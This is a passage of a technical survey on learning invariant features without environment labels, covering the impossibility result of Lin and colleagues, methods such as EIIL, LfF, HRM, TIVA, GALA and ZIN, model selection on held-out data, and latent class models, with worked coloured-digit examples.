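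The theorem does not apply here because its condition fails. A counterexample is the event that a response is either longer than usual and more accurate than average, or shorter than usual and less accurate than average. This event involves length, but its probability is one half at every value of $S$. Such an event exists whenever the bias-free factors are continuous and independent of the spurious ones, so more values of $S$ would not make the theorem apply.

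Under this definition of bias-free, useful detail counts as spurious if longer responses tend to contain more of it, because it then depends on $S$. This is true even if people value the detail for good reasons.

In the second setting, nobody has recorded a surrogate, but several people have rated the responses. Ng and colleagues assume that each person's rating is a linear function of some of the factors, plus noise, and that the ratings vary enough. They can then recover the factors that everyone uses. For example, if one person uses factors 1 to 4 and another uses factors 3 to 5, the shared factors are 3 and 4. The shared factors are the bias-free ones if everyone uses all of the bias-free factors and no spurious factor influences everyone.

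Ng and colleagues acknowledge that their method would therefore treat a preference for long responses as genuine if all the raters shared it. The method also requires a record of who gave each rating, so the rater's identity works like an environment label. They report more robust reward models in experiments on synthetic and text data, but those experiments were in the setting with a surrogate.

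### Knowing the features does not reveal their roles

In nonlinear ICA, the learner does not know which functions of the pixels are the sources, whereas in the invariant learning problem of processes A and B, the learner already has the shape and the colour but does not know which one causes the label. A perfect ICA method could at best turn images into these two features, and the learner would still have to determine which one causes the label.

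The label itself could serve as the auxiliary variable. Shape and colour are independent given the label in both processes, as Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner's theorem requires. A label with two values is not enough, because the theorem requires at least five for two sources. If A and B instead had continuous features and a label with five or more values that affected the features in sufficiently different ways, a learner could identify both features from pooled images without environment labels. But the learner would identify the same two features under either process, and still could not tell which one is invariant.

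In another respect, invariant learning needs less than ICA. If a digit's slant and thickness both caused the label, a predictor would need to exclude colour, but it wouldn't need to separate slant from thickness, because any invertible mixture of the two carries the same information about the label.

ICA can reveal causal roles when its sources are the noise terms of a structural causal model and the label is one of the observed variables. Suppose $X=N_1$ and $Y=X+N_2$, with independent non-Gaussian noise. Linear ICA shows that one noise term affects both variables and the other affects only $Y$, so $X$ must be the cause. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti explain that non-Gaussian noise reveals causal direction in linear models in this way. For general nonlinear equations, their results again require a time series or an observed auxiliary variable.

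## Methods that infer environments from pooled data, and what each assumes

Several methods published since 2020 look for invariant features without environment labels. Such a method can work on a particular data set without contradicting the impossibility theorem, but only by relying on an assumption that favours one process over the alternatives. Most of these assumptions concern the spurious features, and Tan and colleagues point out that they are hard to check because those features might be anything except the direct causes of the label.

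### A first model that relies on the spurious feature

*Environment inference for invariant learning* (EIIL), a method by Creager and colleagues, has two stages. The first trains an ordinary ERM model, called the reference model, and divides the training examples into two groups so that the relation between the model's predictions and the label differs as much as possible across the groups. The second treats the groups as environments and runs IRM or a similar method on them.

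On the coloured digits, the reference model relies on colour. EIIL can then put the digits whose colour matches the label in one group and the rest in the other. Colour agrees with the label 100% of the time in the first group and 0% in the second, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both, so a model trained with IRM on these groups uses shape instead of colour. The contrast is much weaker in the original environments, where colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time. This explains how EIIL could reach 68.4% test accuracy in Creager and colleagues' experiments when IRM with the true environment labels reached 65.5%.

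Creager and colleagues start from a criterion that compares the average label in the two groups among examples with the same prediction. Another division that does just as well on this criterion puts every example labelled 1 in one group and every example labelled 0 in the other. No feature is stable across these groups, not even a direct cause, because the group alone determines the label. Lin and colleagues conclude that a method that can assign each example separately, as EIIL can, is not guaranteed to keep the invariant features. On the coloured digits, EIIL's practical objective avoids this problem by maximizing IRM's gradient penalty. For a reference model that uses only colour and is 85% confident in each prediction, the penalty is zero when examples are grouped by label and largest when they are grouped by whether colour and label agree.

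EIIL still needs a reference model that relies on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues tested this by varying how often they randomly flipped the digit labels. Colour disagrees with the label in 15% of the pooled examples, so shape is the better predictor when they flip fewer than 15% of the labels. EIIL matched or beat IRM when they flipped more than 20%. Between 10% and 20% it did worse than IRM but better than ERM, and below 10% it failed while ERM did well. A reference model programmed to use only colour worked at every flip rate, but programming it requires knowing that colour is the spurious feature.

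Simulations by Lin and colleagues show the same pattern, although the paper does not present them this way. The label agrees with the sign of the invariant feature 80% or 90% of the time. The spurious feature is centred at the label in 99.9% of examples from the first half of the period and in 70%, 80% or 90% of those from the second half. The table gives the lowest accuracy over four test environments. Its settings are ordered by how much more closely the spurious feature tracks the label than the invariant feature does in the pooled data.

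| Spurious feature agrees with label (pooled) | Invariant feature agrees with label | ERM | EIIL | IRM with environment labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 83.3% |
| 85% | 80% | 25.8% | 49.2% | 75.7% |
| 95% | 90% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 76.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 15.1% | 56.4% | 73.4% |
| 95% | 80% | 7.6% | 59.4% | 65.3% |

ERM gets worse down the table and EIIL gets better. In the top row, where the invariant feature is the stronger one, EIIL does far worse than ERM, the ordinary training it is meant to improve on. Someone with only the pooled data can see which feature is stronger but not which is spurious, and so cannot tell which row applies.

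The reference model does not have to rely completely on the spurious feature. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, the background usually matches the kind of bird in the training data. ERM classifies 97.3% of the test images correctly, but only 60.3% of the worst combination, waterbirds on land, which has 56 training examples. EIIL raised accuracy on the worst combination to 78.7%, and a method that knew the true combinations reached 84.6%. EIIL worked better here when Creager and colleagues stopped training the reference model early. They suspect that networks first learn features that are easy to compute, such as background colour.

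### Features that a network learns first

*Learning from Failure* (2020), by Junhyun Nam and colleagues, turns this tendency into a method, usually called LfF. It trains two networks together. The first network's loss reinforces its early predictions, so it comes to rely on whatever it learned first. The second network gives more weight to examples that the first fits poorly. If the first network has learned to recognize backgrounds, these examples are mostly birds on the wrong background, and training on them leads the second network to rely on the bird.

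The method assumes that spurious features are easier to learn than invariant ones. This is plausible for backgrounds and many other image shortcuts, but it is false when the cause is simple and the spurious feature is complicated. For example, people might sort parcels by sticker colour, while the parcels for one city happen to come in unusually shaped boxes. The colour is then both the cause and the easier feature to learn, so the second network would concentrate on the parcels that colour predicts badly, which are mostly sorting errors.

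*Just Train Twice* (2021) trains an ERM model, then trains a second model with more weight on the first one's errors. Like EIIL, it needs the first model to rely on the spurious feature. XRM (2023) instead looks for signs of spurious features in confident mistakes on held-out examples, and Lopez-Paz (2026) suggests looking in a language model's written reasoning, provided that the reasoning is accurate.

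### Features that vary most between clusters

Heterogeneous risk minimization (HRM), developed by Liu and colleagues, alternates between dividing the pooled data into clusters and learning an invariant predictor by comparing those clusters. It uses the result of each round to improve the clusters. According to Lin and colleagues, HRM assumes that the spurious features differ more between clusters than the invariant features do.

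Someone who knows how the data were collected may have reason to believe this. If several hospitals treat similar patients but use different scanners, image brightness will probably vary more than the signs of disease. But if the hospitals use nearly identical scanners, some treat mainly children and others mainly old people, and age is a direct cause of the disease, then the invariant feature varies most. We cannot tell from the clusters which situation is real. Under processes A and B, for instance, HRM receives the same pooled data and forms the same clusters, so the same feature varies most between the clusters.

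HRM gave mixed results in Lin and colleagues' experiments. In all six settings of the simulation above, its accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. On the house-price data, they trained on houses built up to 1950 and tested on later ones. HRM's squared error in the worst test period was 0.57, compared with 0.67 for ERM and 1.39 for EIIL. HRM may have failed in the simulation because it found a poor solution to its optimization problem, so the failure is not clear evidence against the assumption.

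### Inputs that are independent of the label

Tan and colleagues try to avoid assuming how strong the spurious features are or how easy they are to learn. Their method, TIVA, looks for parts of the input that are independent of the label and uses them to divide the data into environments. The scanner in the earlier hospital example is one such part, because half of the patients on each scanner are ill.

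The proof assumes faithfulness, meaning that influences never cancel exactly. Anything the label influences is then statistically dependent on it, so an input that is independent of the label cannot be one of its effects. Once we know all the direct causes of the label, an input that is not an effect gives no further information about the label. Dividing the data by such inputs therefore leaves the relation between the direct causes and the label unchanged. To expose the spurious features, the inputs used to divide the data must also be related to every one of those features.

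The proof covers methods that select whole features from a list. For images, Tan and colleagues instead train a network to compute a function of the pixels that is independent of the label, and such a function can violate faithfulness even when the original features satisfy it. In the coloured digits, for example, shape and colour are each related to the label, but whether they agree with each other is not, because they agree in 67.5% of the pooled examples for each label. A network could therefore divide the digits by this agreement.

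| | Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Digits whose shape and colour agree | 94% | 94% |
| Digits whose shape and colour disagree | 35% | 65% |

Neither feature is stable across these groups, so the comparison would reject the true cause as well as the spurious feature.

TIVA performed well in tests where the input contained a suitable variable. One task was to classify land cover from satellite data, with training data from other continents and test data from Africa. TIVA reached 68.3% accuracy, compared with 58.3% for ERM and 64.8% for EIIL. The inputs included latitude and longitude, so the learner already had information about the environment. On simulated data, the version of TIVA that selects whole features had a worst-case accuracy of 79.6% in the setting in the table's top row, but only 34.8% in the setting in the bottom row, where EIIL reached 59.4%.

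### Reversing the roles of shape and colour

Lin and colleagues tested how several methods behave when the true process changes but the pooled distribution does not. They used the usual coloured digits, which follow process A, and a version they call MCOLOR, which follows process B. In both test sets, the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. Only IRM received the environment labels.

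| Method | Test accuracy, shape invariant | Test accuracy, colour invariant | Conflicts decided by shape, shape invariant | Conflicts decided by shape, colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% | 7% | 7% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% | 88% | 90% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% | 17% | 14% |
| IRM with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% | 87% | 0% |

The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies and are not in the original paper. They estimate how often each method predicts the label suggested by the shape when the colour suggests a different one, assuming that the method predicts the label both features suggest when they agree. If it predicts the shape's label in a share $q$ of the conflicts, its expected test accuracy is $0.10+0.65q$ when shape is invariant and $0.85-0.75q$ when colour is, the same as for the earlier random choice between the two rules. The percentages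 are approximate because a network sometimes misidentifies a digit.

ERM, EIIL and LfF each behaved almost identically on the two data sets. EIIL followed the shape in about 90% of the conflicts, whether or not the shape was the cause. It therefore did well on the usual coloured digits because it consistently followed the weaker feature, which happens to be the invariant one in that benchmark. Only IRM, the one method given information that differed between the two processes, switched features. Training accuracy was also nearly the same on both data sets for ERM (86.4% and 86.3%) but not for IRM (71.4% and 84.9%).

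LfF assumes that the spurious feature is the easier one to learn. This appears to be true of colour in the original digits, so LfF should have turned away from it. Instead, LfF followed colour in most of the conflicts and reached only 21.2% accuracy, which shows that a method can fail to exploit a correct assumption.

The reversal experiment shows which feature each of these methods prefers and how much accuracy depends on that preference. It does not prove the impossibility result, which already implies that no method could reliably use the right feature in both versions without labels. It also does not show how often real data resemble process B. Benchmark designers usually start from a feature they regard as a shortcut and make it highly predictive in the training data, so methods that reject the stronger feature may look better on benchmarks than they would elsewhere.

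### The same ambiguity in graphs

The earlier graph example comes from a model in which Chen and colleagues describe each environment by two numbers, the rates at which the invariant and the spurious piece of a graph disagree with the label. The example's two environments are (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), and swapping the roles of the two pieces leaves the pooled data unchanged. Their impossibility proposition states that there are two sets of training environments with the same pooled distribution but different invariant pieces, and that any learning algorithm fails on at least one of these sets.

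Creating artificial environments does not solve the problem either. Some graph methods split each graph into a supposedly invariant piece and a remainder, then combine pieces from different graphs and keep the label of the supposedly invariant one. Chen and colleagues calculate what happens if such a method confuses the two pieces. They start from the environments (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), where the two numbers are the rates at which the truly invariant piece and the other piece disagree with the label. The method then produces graphs with the rates (0.5, 0.15). The truly invariant piece is now unrelated to the label, so training on the new graphs reinforces the mistake.

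They then propose two assumptions under which they expect learning to be possible. One is variation sufficiency, the requirement that every spurious piece's relation to the label varies between training environments. The other, variation consistency, concerns the strength of the two pieces' relations to the label, which they measure by entropy, the uncertainty that remains about a piece once the label is known. A lower entropy means a stronger relation. In their notation, with $C$ for the invariant and $S$ for the spurious factor, the assumption is

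$$H(C\mid Y)\neq H(S\mid Y)\quad\text{in every training environment.}$$

The table gives the two entropies in bits for their own example and for processes A and B, each with the invariant feature first.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Graph example | 0.72 and 0.47 | 0.72 and 0.88 |
| Graph example with roles exchanged | 0.72 and 0.47 | 0.72 and 0.88 |
| Process A | 0.81 and 0.72 | 0.81 and 0.47 |
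| Process B | 0.61 and 0.72 | 0.61 and 0.88 |

The two numbers differ in every cell, so the assumption as written holds for all four processes. It does not exclude even the example that motivated it. The surrounding text suggests the stronger requirement discussed earlier, that the same piece should have the stronger relation in every environment. That requirement excludes the graph example but not processes A and B. The paper by Chen and colleagues contains evidence against their claim to have resolved Lin and colleagues' counterexample. In their notation, process A consists of the environments (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2). The proof of their impossibility proposition also works when the two pooled rates differ, and applying it to these environments gives rivals such as (0.2, 0.15) and (0.3, 0.15), which are process B.

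To get the information that pooled data lacks, GALA trains an assistant model by ERM and separates the graphs that the assistant classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. It then looks for the subgraph that is most similar across graphs with the same label from the two sets.

We can apply GALA to the pooled data from processes A and B, with shape and colour as the two pieces. The assistant model predicts the label from colour, so colour matches the label in every example it classifies correctly and in none of the others. A correctly classified example and a misclassified one with the same label never share a colour, but they share a shape 62.5% of the time. GALA therefore selects shape, which is right under process A and wrong under process B.

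The theorem that guarantees GALA's success has a further condition, which rules out process B. Among graphs with the same label, the spurious pieces in the two sets must share no information. Taken literally, this condition holds trivially, because independently drawn graphs with the same label share no information about either piece. The argument actually requires that dividing the graphs by the assistant's mistakes breaks the link between the spurious piece and the label. This is a separate assumption, although Chen and colleagues describe the condition as an implication of variation sufficiency. Process B satisfies sufficiency but violates the condition, because its spurious feature, shape, matches the label 75% of the time in both sets. For these processes, the condition amounts to EIIL's assumption that the first model relies on the spurious feature.

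Chen and colleagues argue that GALA also works when the invariant feature is the stronger one, because ERM then learns both features. Learning both does not help under process B, because the best ERM predictor still predicts from the colour whenever the two features conflict. The assistant therefore makes the same mistakes as before.

### Choosing a model on held-out data

Researchers usually train many versions of a method, with different settings and random seeds, and keep the one that scores best on held-out data. If the held-out data come from the pooled distribution, the theorem still applies to this selection. The training and held-out examples together have the same distribution under processes A and B, so the scores and the choice based on them do too. This is true whether the score is accuracy, calibration or the worst result over inferred environments, because all of these are calculated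 from the same examples.

Held-out data from a different distribution can quickly show whether process A or process B generated the data. With 20 digits from the test environment, under process A, predicting from shape gives about 15 correct answers and predicting from colour gives about two. Under process B, shape gives about two and colour about 17. Even a small validation set can be enough, because choosing between the two processes takes only one bit of information.

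A validation set with group labels can also settle which feature the model should use, even if it has the same distribution as the training data. Suppose we choose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy, and the groups are the four combinations of label and colour. A model that follows colour is always wrong in two of these groups, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%, while a model that follows shape scores 75%. If the groups are instead the combinations of label and shape, the shape model scores 0% and the colour model scores 85%. Colour is already visible in the image, so the useful information in the group labels is the annotator's decision that the model should not depend on colour.

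Some methods that train without environment labels have still used annotated validation data or knowledge of the expected shift. In a toxic comment detection task, Creager and colleagues tuned every method, including EIIL, by its validation accuracy on the worst identity group. EIIL raised test accuracy on that group from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for a method trained with the group labels. Lin and colleagues note that *Just Train Twice* uses a small annotated validation set to choose its settings. Creager and colleagues also say that the choice of reference model is crucial for EIIL. They suggest choosing one that does much worse on validation data with the expected kind of shift than on the training data, which requires knowing what kind of shift to expect.

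The validation data may also help explain GALA's experimental results. In graph data with three classes, Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the invariant and spurious pieces and tested the models on graphs with no spurious correlation. When the invariant piece was stronger (0.8 against 0.6), GALA reached 84.3% accuracy and ERM 77.3%. When the spurious piece was stronger (0.9 against 0.7), GALA reached 72.5% and ERM 42.7%. GALA did well in both cases, which pooled data alone could not guarantee.

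But Chen and colleagues did not draw the validation graphs from the training distribution. They lowered the strength of the spurious piece in these graphs by up to 0.2, so that the invariant piece was at least as strong as the spurious one in all four data sets of this kind. They then used the graphs to choose the weight on GALA's penalty, among other settings. A small weight leaves the model close to ERM, and a large one pushes it away from the piece that the assistant model relies on. Tuning on such graphs can therefore select a small weight when the invariant piece is stronger and a large one when the spurious piece is.

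The help was greater in the graph version of the coloured digits, where the colour was reversed in the validation data just as in the test data. GALA reached 68.9% there and ERM 21.6%. On the other seven realistic data sets, six from drug discovery and one of sentences, GALA's average score was only about two points higher than ERM's. Chen and colleagues selected the competing methods on the same validation data, so GALA's advantage over them is evidence that it makes better use of a shifted validation set, which is different from finding the invariant piece in pooled data.

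## When pooled data can reveal the environments

Pooling hides the environments in processes A and B because only one feature changes between environments. Each example shows a single match or mismatch of that feature, so process A's rates of 80% and 90% look like a constant 85%. Similarly, if someone picks one of two biased coins at random and tosses it once, the results reveal only the average bias, however many times they repeat this. If they tossed each chosen coin three times, heads would tend to occur together within each set of three, which would reveal that there was more than one coin. Pooled data contain the same kind of pattern when several features change together with the environment.

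### Three features that change together

Suppose each image's colour, background and border are spurious features. Each feature matches the label 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, and half the examples come from each environment. Within an environment, the three matches are independent of each other and of whether the label is 0 or 1.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled | If all matches were independent |
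|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particular feature matches | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two particular features both match | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| All three match | 0.729 | 0.343 | 0.536 | 0.512 |

The pooled figures are higher than those in the last column because a match on colour makes it more likely that the example came from environment 1, where the background is also more likely to match.

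The three pooled figures determine the two rates and the shares. Call the rates $p$ and $q$, and let $a=p+q$ and $b=pq$. Both rates satisfy $t^2=at-b$, and therefore also $t^3=at^2-bt$. Averaging these two equations over the environments gives

$$0.65=0.8a-b,\qquad 0.536=0.65a-0.8b.$$

The solution is $a=1.6$ and $b=0.63$, so the rates are 0.9 and 0.7. Their weighted average is 0.8 only if the two environments have equal shares.

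A fourth feature, the digit's shape, matches the label 75% of the time in both environments. Shape and colour both match in 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of the pooled examples, so a match on one gives no information about the other. The learner can conclude that the shape's rate is the same in both recovered environments, and so identify shape as the invariant feature without environment labels. The stability test requires only the rates in each environment, so it works even though the learner cannot reliably tell which environment an example came from. Even when all three spurious features match, the probability that the example came from environment 1 is only 68%.

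Two spurious features would not be enough to reveal the environments. The figures for colour and background also fit a mixture in which both features always match in 20% of the examples and each matches 75% of the time in the rest. Adding the border separates the two explanations, but only slightly: all three features would match in 53.75% of the examples under this mixture, instead of 53.6%. About 1,000 examples are enough to put the dependence between colour and background two standard errors from zero, but separating the two explanations by the same margin takes about 10,000, even using every pattern of matches.

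### How many features are enough

Statisticians call this kind of model a *latent class model*: each example belongs to a hidden class, and the observed variables are independent within each class. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, build on a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s for three observed variables. For $r$ classes, let $M_j$ be the matrix whose rows give the distribution of variable $j$ in each class. Its *Kruskal rank* $I_j$ is the largest number such that every set of $I_j$ rows is linearly independent. If every class has a positive share and

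$$I_1+I_2+I_3\ge 2r+2,$$

then the pooled distribution determines the shares and all three matrices. Only the order of the classes remains unknown.

In the example, the rows for colour are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3). They are linearly independent because the rates differ, so the Kruskal rank is 2. The three ranks add up to 6, exactly what two classes require. The features need not have the same two rates, but all three must change between the environments. If shape replaced the border, the condition would fail because the two rows for shape are identical and have rank 1.

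More environments require more features. Allman and colleagues show that $2\lceil\log_2 r\rceil+1$ binary features are enough to identify $r$ environments for almost all parameter values, which means five features for four environments and nine for ten. Counting unknowns can be misleading. With three environments and four binary features, there are 14 unknowns and 15 free probabilities, yet infinitely many solutions fit the same data. Continuous features also work if there are at least three and each one's distributions in the different environments are linearly independent, a condition restated in *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning* (Saha, Bates and Shah, 2026).

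If a feature's rate of matching depends on the label, the learner has to analyse the examples labelled 0 and those labelled 1 separately. This produces two classes for each label, and the learner has no way to determine which classes belong to the same environment. Suppose environment 1 supplies 30% of the examples, and the learner wrongly combines its examples labelled 0 with those labelled 1 from environment 2. Among digits with shape 1, the label would then be 1 in 87.5% of cases in one supposed environment and 56% in the other, so the learner would reject the invariant feature. The learner could avoid this mistake by matching the classes by size, but only if both labels are equally or nearly equally common in every environment.

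### Separating mixtures of causal models

Real features often influence each other even within one environment. *Causal Inference Despite Limited Global Confounding via Mixture Models* (Gordon, Mazaheri and colleagues, 2021) allows this, provided that all environments share a causal graph that the learner already knows. A variable's *Markov boundary* consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Within an environment, a variable is independent of all the others given its boundary. The method holds the boundaries of several variables fixed, which makes those variables independent within each environment, and then solves a latent class problem. It repeats this for other variables and values, then matches the classes across runs.

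The method needs many variables and a small number of sufficiently different sources. For two sources and binary variables, it needs at least six variables if the graph is a simple path, and at least 768 if a variable can have up to three neighbours. Process A is a path of three variables, which is too few. The method also assumes that the graph is known. This assumption is too strong to be useful for invariant learning, because the graph already shows which features cause the label. Gordon and colleagues suggest learning the graph from one of the data sets before merging them, which is possible only if someone kept that data set separate.

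The method in *Causal Discovery in Mixtures of Populations* (Mazaheri, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) does not require a known causal graph. If two variables are independent within each of $k$ sources, their table of joint probabilities is a sum of $k$ tables of rank one, so its rank is at most $k$. If one variable directly influences the other and both have enough possible values, the rank is usually higher, so the learner can detect direct influences by testing the rank. With enough variables, this recovers the graph up to Markov equivalence. For two sources and at most two neighbours per variable, the proof requires more than 76 binary variables, although simulations with seven gave good results on sparse graphs.

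This result has limited use for finding invariant features. Processes A and B are Markov equivalent, so the recovered graph would not distinguish between them. The theorem also assumes that the source directly affects every observed variable. If the label is one of those variables, its equation changes between sources, so its direct causes are no longer invariant.

*Disentangling Mixtures of Unknown Causal Interventions* (Kumar and Sinha, 2022) treats the components of the mixture as interventions. Its motivating example is gene editing, which can cut DNA at unintended places that differ from one animal to the next. The paper assumes that the learner knows both the causal graph and the distribution without interventions. Even then, the pooled data may not determine the interventions. If a variable is normally a fair coin toss, setting it to 0 in 20% of cases and to 1 in another 20% leaves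 the overall distribution unchanged.

Kumar and Sinha prove that the solution is unique under two conditions: every combination of values has positive probability without interventions, and each variable has at least one value that no intervention sets. The second condition is mild for a variable with many values. For a binary variable, it means that all interventions set the variable to the same value. The coin example violates this condition, but its pooled data look as if nobody had intervened, so they cannot reveal the violation.

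Assuming a particular form for the equations can also make the components recoverable. *Learning Mixtures of Unknown Causal Interventions* (2024) proves this for linear equations with Gaussian noise. In the earlier Gaussian example, the effect's noise was positive 75% of the time in one environment and 25% in the other. The proof does not cover that example because the noise is Gaussian only after pooling. A learner who assumed Gaussian noise in every environment would conclude that there was only one environment.

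If the graphs differ between components, the problem is harder. *Interventional Causal Discovery in a Mixture of DAGs* (2024) shows that even experiments cannot identify the separate graphs without further assumptions. But in simulations with 100 observations of 20 variables, drawn equally from two random graphs, the method in *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025) clustered the observations and inferred the graphs about as well as when given the true clusters. The simulated data followed the mixture structure that the method assumes.

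We may know where a change occurred but not what kind of change it was. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) considers changes to a variable itself and errors in measuring it. If the variable does not affect any others, both can produce the same distribution. In process A, for example, pooled images could not show whether the ink had changed or the camera had recorded it wrongly.

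### Direct influence instead of environments

The impossibility theorem of Lin and colleagues still applies to the example with three spurious features, because a different process can produce the same dependence without any change in those features between environments. In one such process, the colour is a fair coin toss and the background matches it 70% of the time. When the two match, the border matches them in about 78.6% of cases. Otherwise, the border is another fair coin toss.

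In this rival process, colour, background and border cause the label. When all three are equal, the label takes their common value about 97.5% of the time. Otherwise, it takes the majority value 76% of the time. The shape then copies the label with probability 80% in one environment and 70% in the other. The pooled probabilities are the same as before, but now the three causes are the invariant features and the shape is spurious. A learner using the latent class method would still find rates of 90% and 70%, and would wrongly choose the shape.

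Assuming that the three features are independent given the label and the environment rules out this process. With only three binary features, the pooled data can hardly test this assumption, because a model with two classes has seven unknowns (one share and six rates) and the patterns of matches have only seven free probabilities. *Tensors of Nonnegative Rank Two* (2013) describes exactly which distributions such a model can produce, using a rank condition and a set of inequalities. For three binary features, the rank condition always holds, so only the inequalities can fail. For example, they would fail if every pair of features matched the label together less often than chance.

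A fourth feature makes the assumption testable, because there are then 15 free probabilities and only nine unknowns. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* describes such a check for laboratory tests, which involves adding correlations between the tests to the model and seeing whether the fit improves. Passing this check supports the assumption but does not prove it, because direct influences of exactly the right strengths would also pass. Ruling out that coincidence requires an assumption similar to faithfulness.

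The assumption often fails in medicine, where the method has long been used. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that different tests may measure the same biomarker, or may all work better on severe cases, and that ignoring the resulting dependence can bias the estimates. *Detecting Conditional Dependence Using Flexible Bayesian Latent Class Analysis* adds that unmodelled dependence can create spurious classes. Image features can also be dependent within a single environment, for example if colour and background both depend on the lighting.

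Assuming independence within classes also rules out little unless the learner limits the number of classes. *Dependent Latent Class Models* (2022) points out that adding enough classes removes any dependence, and one class for every possible pattern of values is always enough. Mazaheri and colleagues find a corresponding trade-off in causal graphs, where assuming too many sources gives very few arrows and assuming too few gives far too many. They suggest adjusting the number of sources until the graph is neither nearly empty nor nearly complete, but this relies on a belief about what the graph should look like. If the learner knows that two variables are independent within every source, the rank of their joint probability table can reveal the number of sources, provided the variables have enough possible values.

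### A hidden class may not be an environment

Even if the independence assumption holds and the number of classes is right, the classes may not be environments. Suppose half the patients at every hospital have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild one. Each of three signs matches the diagnosis 90% of the time among the severe cases and 70% among the mild ones. The pooled data are the same as in the example with colour, background and border, but here each sign matches the diagnosis 80% of the time at every hospital. A learner who treated the two forms as environments would reject all three signs, even though they would work equally well at a new hospital with the same mix of patients.

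Recent work on hidden classes in causal inference often looks for subtypes of this kind. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (Sood and Shah, 2026) gives an example in which the hidden class is the type of diabetes. Patients on higher doses of insulin have higher blood sugar overall, but lower blood sugar within each type. Saha and colleagues apply their method to data on smoking in pregnancy and birth weight, and find three classes that they interpret as socioeconomic groups. In both models, the hidden class can affect the outcome directly, which an environment must not do if the label's equation is to stay the same.

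Sood and Shah distinguish between recovering the classes of a mixture and identifying a causal effect, and they list validating structural assumptions empirically as an open problem. Invariant learning also requires that the recovered classes correspond to sources of data. Pooled data cannot show whether they do, because the same equations apply whether the hidden class is a hospital or a subtype. A record of each patient's hospital could distinguish the two cases, since the mix of classes would differ between hospitals only if the classes were linked to where the data came from.

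## How much information about environments is enough

Many data sets have no environment labels but still record something about each example's origin, such as the date of a photograph, the coordinates of a satellite image or the year in which a house was built. In nonlinear independent component analysis, an auxiliary variable of this kind can make the sources identifiable. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses such a variable, $Z$, to look for invariant features. It learns a function $\rho$ that divides the examples into a fixed number of groups using only $Z$, then searches for features whose relation to the label is the same in every group.

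### Two conditions on the auxiliary variable

Let $H(Y\mid\Phi)$ be the lowest average loss that any predictor can reach using the features $\Phi$. With the usual logarithmic loss, this is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows the features. With unlimited data, ZIN chooses the features that minimize

$$H(Y\mid\Phi)+\lambda\,\max_{\rho}\big[H(Y\mid\Phi)-H(Y\mid\Phi,\rho(Z))\big].$$

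The bracket measures how much a predictor gains from knowing the group as well as the features. It is zero if the features relate to the label in the same way in every group. Because of the maximum, ZIN scores each set of features using the division that makes the set look least stable. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN selects exactly the direct causes under two conditions. The *invariance preserving* condition is that no division based on $Z$ helps to predict the label once the predictor has all the invariant features:

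$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for every }\rho.$$

The *non-invariance distinguishing* condition is that for each spurious feature $X_s^k$ some division exposes it:

$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C>0\quad\text{for some }\rho.$$

Process A, in which the digit's shape causes the label, meets both conditions if $Z$ is the true environment. The table gives the losses in bits.

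| Features used | Loss without the environment | Loss with the environment | Penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0 |
| Colour | 0.610 | 0.595 | 0.014 |
| Both | 0.511 | 0.499 | 0.012 |

With no penalty, using both features gives the lowest loss. With $\lambda=30$, the penalised loss is 0.81 for shape, 1.04 for colour and 0.88 for both, so ZIN selects shape. This requires $\lambda$ to exceed about 24 because the two environments differ only slightly. In practice, $\lambda$ cannot be arbitrarily large, since it also multiplies the errors of imperfectly fitted predictors.

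The proof follows the same pattern. The full set of direct causes has no penalty. Any set with a spurious feature has a positive penalty, which outweighs the gain in prediction if $\lambda$ is large enough. A set that leaves out a direct cause may also have no penalty, but it predicts the label less well.

This argument also assumes that every feature adds some information about the label, whatever else is known, and that adding features never removes a penalty. Both assumptions fail for a variable that affects the label only through the label's direct causes. If the writer's age influences only the shape, age adds no information once the shape is known, and any penalty for age alone disappears when shape is included. Lin and colleagues suggest removing such variables beforehand.

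Both conditions are also necessary for ZIN. If some division makes the direct causes look unstable, they receive a penalty, and if $\lambda$ is large, another set of features can have a lower total. If no division exposes a spurious feature, adding it to the direct causes improves prediction without adding a penalty, so ZIN includes it. A richer $Z$ allows more divisions, which makes it easier to expose the spurious features but also easier to make the direct causes look unstable.

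### Dividing the data by inputs and labels

Letting $Z$ be the example itself, $(X,Y)$, does not remove the need for extra information, because $\rho$ could then divide the examples by label, as EIIL can. Even the direct causes would look unstable, which violates the preserving condition. The penalty for any set of features becomes its whole loss, so the total is $(1+\lambda)H(Y\mid\Phi)$. Using every feature minimizes this total, as in ERM.

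Using only the inputs, without the label, does not solve the problem. In process A, $\rho$ could divide the digits by colour. Among digits with shape 1, 94% have the label 1 if their colour is 1, but only 35% do if their colour is 0. The relation between shape and label therefore differs between the two colour groups, even though shape causes the label.

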